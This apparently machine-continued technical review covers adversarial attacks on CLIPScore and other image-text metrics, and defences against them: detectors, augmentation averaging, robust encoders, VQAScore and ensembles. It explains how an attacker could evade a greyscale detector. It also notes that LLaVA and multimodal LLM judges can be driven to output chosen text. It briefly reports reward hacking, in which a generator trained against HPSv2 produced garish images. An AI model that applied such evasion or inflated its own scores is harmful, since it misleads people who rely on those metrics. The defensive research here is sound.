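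In *Learning to Verify*, 97% to 100% of the successful attack images got past four standard detectors when the attacks targeted those detectors directly. The paper's own detector, a second network trained on attacks against itself, let through 51% to 57%. Without that training, it let through 99.8% on CIFAR-10. Even the trained detector missed about 95% of the images on two of the three collections when the attack limited the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel value. These were attacks on classifiers, but they suggest that a detector can partly resist the kind of adaptive attack it was trained on and still fail against another kind.

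### Could an attacker evade the greyscale test?

Chen and colleagues argue that their test is hard to evade because an attacker has to keep the absolute change small, the relative change small and the score high, and these goals conflict. They do not test this claim with an attack.

The attacker's task is easier than argued. The test flags an image only if both changes exceed their thresholds, so the attacker only has to keep one of them small. With the thresholds from the earlier example, an image that scores 0.40 in colour and 0.31 in grey passes, because its absolute change is only 0.09. Its score is still well above that of a typical true match.

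An attacker could search for an image that scores high in both colour and greyscale by including the grey version in the objective. Greyscale conversion is a weighted sum of each pixel's red, green and blue values, so backpropagation can pass through it.

The attacker could also keep the whole image grey, for example by starting from a black-and-white photograph. If every pixel has equal red, green and blue values, converting the image to greyscale changes nothing, so $D(x)$ is zero and the test cannot flag it. A defender could not reject all grey images without also rejecting genuine ones.

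This restriction leaves the attacker with one free value per pixel instead of three, which makes the search harder, though perhaps not by much. For a small signed step, the slope of the shared value is the sum of the three separate slopes. If those slopes are unrelated, their sum is typically √3 times as large as one of them, whereas changing each value separately would give a factor of 3, so the score rises about 58% as far. In the earlier example, a cap of 2 out of 255 would raise the cosine by about 0.05 instead of 0.08, and a cap of 3.5 would bring the increase back to 0.08.

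*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found a trade-off like the one Chen and colleagues describe. It tested defences against printed patterns that mislead programs for locating objects. Adaptive attacks got past many of the defences, but some held up because hiding the pattern's telltale features also made it less effective. An equivalent experiment for the greyscale test would measure the highest score an image can reach while staying below one of the thresholds. If that score were below the roughly 0.3 of a true match, evading detection would conflict with scoring highly.

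## Making the score harder to raise

Besides using a detector to screen out manipulated images, a defender can change CLIPScore itself so that an attacker gains less from altering an image. The smallest change is to average CLIP's score over several altered copies of the image. Moving the image and text vectors closer together also takes little work, but attackers who targeted the shifted score still produced images that outscored up to 63% of real photographs. Retraining CLIP's image encoder takes more work, and replacing CLIP with a different model is the most drastic change.

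### Averaging over altered copies

When Liu and colleagues found how easily a search could fool CLIP, they replaced its score with an average that they call AugCLIP:

$$s_{\text{Aug}}(x,c) = \mathbb{E}_{T}\bigl[s(T(x),c)\bigr].$$

$T$ is a random alteration of the image. The alterations were colour changes, shifts, resizing and cutouts, which blank out part of the picture. A pattern has to work on most of the altered copies to raise the average.

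Liu and colleagues searched BigGAN's images for a cat, starting from a dog. Maximising the plain score only recoloured the dog slightly, while maximising the averaged score quickly turned it into a white cat. The plain score rose by a similar amount in both searches, so it could not distinguish the cat from the recoloured dog, but the averaged score could. The averaged score was also robust when they attacked a photograph with a single signed gradient step.

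Neither example is a strict test. A strict test would run many steps on the pixels, target the average itself and cap the change to each pixel value. The cat search targeted the average, but it could raise the score legitimately by drawing a cat. With a cap of 2 out of 255, the picture would still show a dog, and it is uncertain how far the average could rise.

An attacker can follow the gradient of the average by sampling $M$ alterations and averaging their gradients:

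$$\nabla_x s_{\text{Aug}} \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\nabla_x\, s(T_i(x),c).$$

If the $M$ gradients are equally long and have a mean pairwise cosine of $r$, their average is $\sqrt{(1+(M-1)r)/M}$ times as long as a single gradient. This factor approaches $\sqrt{r}$ as $M$ grows. For example, if $r = 0.1$ and $M$ is large, the factor is about 0.32, so a signed step that would raise the plain score by 0.08 raises the average by only about 0.025. Increasing the cap from 2 to about 6 would restore the 0.08 gain. With averaging, the attacker therefore needs a larger cap, but averaging blocks the attack only if $r$ is close to zero.

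There is some evidence that they have something in common. The hubs that Zhang and colleagues optimised over random alterations still came first for 24.6% of queries in a system that altered its images. Croce and colleagues ran a freer search, with 1,000 steps and 32 altered views of the image at each step, and got interpretable pictures of the target from ordinary CLIP models. Without the altered views, those models had mainly produced noise. So when the pixels can change freely, averaging over altered views seems to push the search towards a real likeness. That result does not cover an attacker who can make only small changes to the pixels.

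Averaging also has practical drawbacks. Scoring 32 copies takes 32 passes through the encoder. The score varies slightly between runs if the copies are random, but with a fixed set the attacker knows exactly which copies to target. Random colour changes could also make the score less reliable for texts that name a colour.

*ATAC* (2025) and *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) build on this idea, using altered views to protect CLIP when it classifies images. The second combines the original image with copies that are shifted or rotated, recoloured, blurred or noisy. Both defences are designed to recover the right label, but that isn't enough to protect a metric, because the right label can rank first while its score is still too high.

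### Training the encoder on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the encoder itself. For each batch of training images, the procedure attacks the current encoder with a few steps of PGD and then adjusts the weights to reduce the damage:

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_{x}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathcal{L}_{\theta}(x+\delta).$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how much damage it does. Each batch needs new attacks because the encoder keeps changing. This multiplies the compute needed for training, but scoring an image afterwards takes the same compute as before.

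*Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* applies this to CLIP and adds a second loss. Its model, CLIP-JEM, comes in several sizes, and one starts from OpenAI's ViT-B/32, the model behind CLIPScore. Training changes only the image encoder. In the adversarial part, small changes are made to a real image to weaken its match with its caption, and the encoder is trained to keep the score high despite them.

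The added loss deals with false high scores. For each caption, the procedure starts from random pixels and takes 50 gradient steps to raise the cosine, which amounts to a short version of the free-descent attack. It then treats the results as wrong answers. For a caption $t_k$ with real image $x_k$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{energy}} = -\log\frac{e^{\kappa s(x_k,t_k)}}{\sum_j e^{\kappa s(x_j,t_k)}+\sum_j e^{\kappa s(\tilde{x}_j,t_k)}},$$

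where the $\tilde{x}_j$ are the optimised images and κ is CLIP's scale factor. Suppose κ is 100, the real image scores 0.30 and one optimised image scores 0.40. Ignoring the other images, the loss is about 10. If training lowers the optimised image to 0.20, the loss falls almost to zero. The full objective adds this loss to the adversarial one with a weight of 0.1.

The paper tested the result on TEdBench, the set of photographs and edit descriptions used in the earlier example of an attack capped at 2 out of 255. The attack is designed to lower the scores of proper edits and raise all the others.

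| Image | CLIP | CLIP, attacked | CLIP-JEM | CLIP-JEM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properly edited | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.202 | 0.195 |
| Unedited | 0.274 | 0.355 | 0.181 | 0.187 |
| Noise | 0.203 | 0.304 | 0.091 | 0.096 |

With ordinary CLIP, the attack raised the scores of unedited photographs by 0.081, to well above the 0.303 for unattacked proper edits. With CLIP-JEM, the unedited photographs' scores rose by less than 0.006 and stayed below those of the proper edits, even though the attack had lowered the proper edits' scores.

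This is the most direct evidence that retraining can protect CLIPScore, but the margin is small. CLIP-JEM scored the proper edits 0.021 higher than the unedited photographs before the attack and only 0.009 higher afterwards. If the shifts in score grew in proportion to the cap, the unedited photographs would overtake the proper edits at a cap of about 3.4, or about 7.5 if the attacker could alter only the unedited photographs. The paper reports tests on one benchmark with one small cap, and it does not give the number of attack steps. That number matters because Zhang and colleagues got much higher scores from ordinary models with 7,500 steps than with 200.

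It is also unclear which loss is responsible for the improvement. The paper compared versions trained briefly with one loss or both, but judged them by the pictures they generated. A separate experiment mixed random noise into the edited pictures. Ordinary CLIP gave noisier pictures higher scores until the mix reached about 45% noise, while CLIP-JEM's score fell as the noise increased. The added loss probably explains this, since it trains the encoder to give unnatural images low scores.

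### What other robust encoders protect, and at what cost

Most work on robust versions of CLIP measures classification instead of CLIPScore. Two training methods recur in it, and Croce and colleagues compare them. TeCoA attacks the probability of the correct label. FARE, which comes from the 2024 paper *Robust CLIP*, uses no labels and attacks the image vector itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\bigl\lVert \mathbf{g}_{\text{orig}}(x)-\mathbf{g}(x+\delta)\bigr\rVert^2.$$

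The new encoder $\mathbf{g}$ has to give an attacked image nearly the same vector that the original encoder $\mathbf{g}_{\text{orig}}$ gave the clean one.

FARE's objective suits CLIPScore better than TeCoA's. If two image vectors of length 1 are close together, their cosines with any text must also be close, so limiting how far an attack can move the image vector protects the score for every prompt at once. TeCoA's loss depends only on the differences between the image's cosines with the labels. An attack that raised all of those cosines by 0.2 would leave the loss unchanged, but each label's CLIPScore would rise by 0.5.

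The costs depend on the task. These are the results for ViT-B/32 models from OpenCLIP, which Croce and colleagues trained against changes of up to 4 out of 255:

| Test | Ordinary CLIP | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people about similar pictures | 85.1% | 91.1% | 91.0% |
| The same, attacked with a cap of 4 | 0.0% | 71.8% | 79.1% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 66.1% | 55.4% | 58.3% |
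| The same, attacked with a cap of 2 | 0.0% | 32.6% | 41.5% |
| Accuracy on 13 other collections | 70.4% | 53.8% | 46.8% |
| The same, attacked with a cap of 2 | 0.0% | 35.5% | 34.5% |

Robust training improved agreement with people on a test that uses only images, but it reduced classification accuracy. Croce and colleagues leave its effect on image-text matching to future work, and it could improve or worsen the matching. There is a reason to expect some loss, because CLIPScore compares an image with a text, as classification does.

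They checked the attack thoroughly. On another FARE model, raising the number of attack steps from 100 to 1,000 caused no further loss of agreement under the same cap. A gradient-free attack with 5,000 queries also found no new weakness.

Training with a smaller cap and using a larger model seem to reduce the loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, used FARE image encoders trained with a cap of 2. The ViT-L/14 version was 74.7% accurate on ImageNet, only 1.7 points below ordinary CLIP's 76.4%. Under attack, its accuracy was 47.6%, while ordinary CLIP's fell to 0%.

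Abad Rocamora and colleagues also trained the text encoder to resist typing changes, with a method called LEAF. This defence matters if the person who uploads a picture also supplies its caption, but it is not needed when only the image is altered. With both encoders robust, ViT-L/14 ranked the correct MS COCO photograph first for 48.7% of captions, compared with 49.1% for ordinary CLIP. For the much larger ViT-g/14, the figure fell from 60.6% to 56.0%. This task is close to what CLIPScore does, so the small loss on ViT-L/14 is encouraging. The researchers did not test attacks that alter the image and the text together.

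Papers from 2026 further reduce the loss of accuracy but do not eliminate it. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports accuracy on clean images 2.5% higher than FARE's on average, which narrows the gap to ordinary CLIP. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) trains on image-text pairs from the web and penalises large movements of the image vector. In its tests across 14 collections, ordinary CLIP was right 62.03% of the time on clean images and 0.05% of the time under an attack with a cap of 1.

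The classification results do not measure how high an attacker can raise the cosine between an image and a chosen text. To find out, a tester could repeat Zhang and colleagues' random-label attack on one of the public robust encoders and compare the result with the cosine of 0.57 that the attack reached on an ordinary model under a cap of 1.

### Asking a question-answering model

A defender can also stop using the cosine. VQAScore gives the picture to a model that answers questions about images and asks whether the text is true of it. *Syllables to Scenes* (2025) gives the wording of the question, which makes the score

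$$\text{VQAScore}(x,c) = P\bigl(\text{“Yes”}\mid x,\ \text{“Does this image show ‘}c\text{’?”}\bigr).$$

CLIP encodes the image separately from the text. The question-answering model processes the image and text together, so the wording can affect which parts of the image it uses.

VQAScore and CLIPScore shifted by similar numbers of points in Zhang and Wan's one-level test, but their scores had very different spreads. This table compares each metric's shift with the gap between the best and worst of the study's four generators, and also includes DSGScore.

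| Score | Average shift | Largest shift | Gap between best and worst generator | Average shift as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore (times 100) | 0.74 | 7.30 | 0.63 | 117% |
| VQAScore | 0.44 | 10.36 | 14.92 | 3% |
| DSGScore | 3.09 | 50.00 | 10.43 | 30% |

VQAScore was also the only one of the three measures that ranked the generators in the same order with all three random seeds, so it is the steadiest for comparing generators. It is less dependable for a single picture. The score for one image of a green hot rod fell from 43.85 to 33.49 after a change nobody could see.

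That change was not an attack, and an attacker with the model's weights can use backpropagation to raise the probability of "Yes", just as they can raise a cosine. Many question-answering models may also inherit CLIP's weakness because, according to *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), most large models that handle images and text take their image encoder from CLIP. LLaVA, the chatbot that produced the attacker's chosen text in every trial with a cap of 2, uses CLIP's encoder. An attacker who can make a model write any sentence should easily be able to make it answer "Yes".

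*On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) adapts existing attacks to chatbots that grade pictures. In one setting, the attack uses the text that the picture should match as its target, to inflate the chatbot's rating of how well the two match. Attacks on CLIPScore have the same goal.

Scores trained on human preferences also fail under optimisation. HPSv2 was trained on people's choices between generated pictures. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), an image generator trained to maximise HPSv2 kept scoring higher even as its pictures became garish and over-saturated at around step 160. Training with another score, UnifiedReward, led to the same failure, but later. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this risk applies to all such scores, because each covers only part of what makes a picture good. These experiments trained a generator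 rather than altering the pixels of a single image, so they do not show how small a pixel change would inflate an HPSv2 score.

### Using several models together

Images altered to score high on one model often score low on another, so a defender might score each image with several models and combine the results. If an attack raises one encoder's cosine to 0.87 and leaves two others at 0.15, the mean is 0.39, still above a typical true match, while the lowest score, 0.15, reveals the mismatch. Taking the lowest score is therefore safer, provided the defender first divides each score by that model's usual score for true matches. Otherwise CLIP-JEM's score would nearly always be the lowest, because it gives good matches only about 0.20.

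Requiring an image to pass every model also rejects more genuine images. If each of three models wrongly rejects 5% of them, and their mistakes are independent, the combination rejects about 14%.

An attacker who knows all the models can attack them together by repeatedly raising whichever score is lowest, as in an attack on several prompts. Using several models provides little protection by itself. DreamSim combines three ordinary encoders, and its agreement with people fell to 0.5% under attack. A single robust encoder that Croce and colleagues trained on the same human choices agreed with people 95.3% of the time before the attack and 85.6% under an attack with the same cap.

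Combining scores can still help against ordinary errors. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) used several scores to choose training examples for models that fill in missing parts of pictures. The combination ranked first or second in 11 of 12 evaluations with one model and in 7 of 12 with another. However, the paper suggests that HPSv2 and many of the other scores share biases, in which case adding more of them would not correct those biases. A defender gains most from combining models with different architectures and training data, especially if the attacker does not know which models are in use.

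### Benchmarks, filters and search

Organisers of an image-generator benchmark should run the generators themselves instead of accepting image files, because changing each pixel value by one level could be enough to reverse a ranking. Running the generators does not stop a team from training on CLIPScore, so the organisers should also report scores from a metric that no team used as a reward. VQAScore is a reasonable choice because its ranking stayed the same across all three seeds. Because of the HPSv2 result, people should also look at a sample of the images, starting with those the metrics rate most differently.

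A filter for training data should recompress each image before scoring it and keep the recompressed copy for training. Compression alone defeated most of the dotted canvases. Since attackers can prepare for compression, the filter should also require a good score from a robust encoder. For this score, it should keep a fixed share of the best-scoring pairs instead of using a fixed threshold of 0.28, because CLIP-JEM gave even proper edits only 0.202 on average. The extra false rejections matter less for filtering than for other uses, as long as the collection is large.

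In image search, a robust image encoder adds no computation per query, because the system computes each picture's vector once and stores it. The retrieval results for LEAF suggest that such an encoder would lower how often the right picture comes first by 0.4 to 4.7 points, depending on the model. The operator should also count how many different queries each picture ranks first for. A simple limit on that count would have caught the hub that Zhang and colleagues made, which ranked first for 85.1% of their queries.

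The limit would miss hubs aimed at captions containing one particular word, because these came first for only about 50 of the 25,000 queries in that test. To counter them, the system could rerank the first 20 results by VQAScore. This takes 20 runs of a large model per query, so it may be practical only for searches where a planted picture would do real harm.
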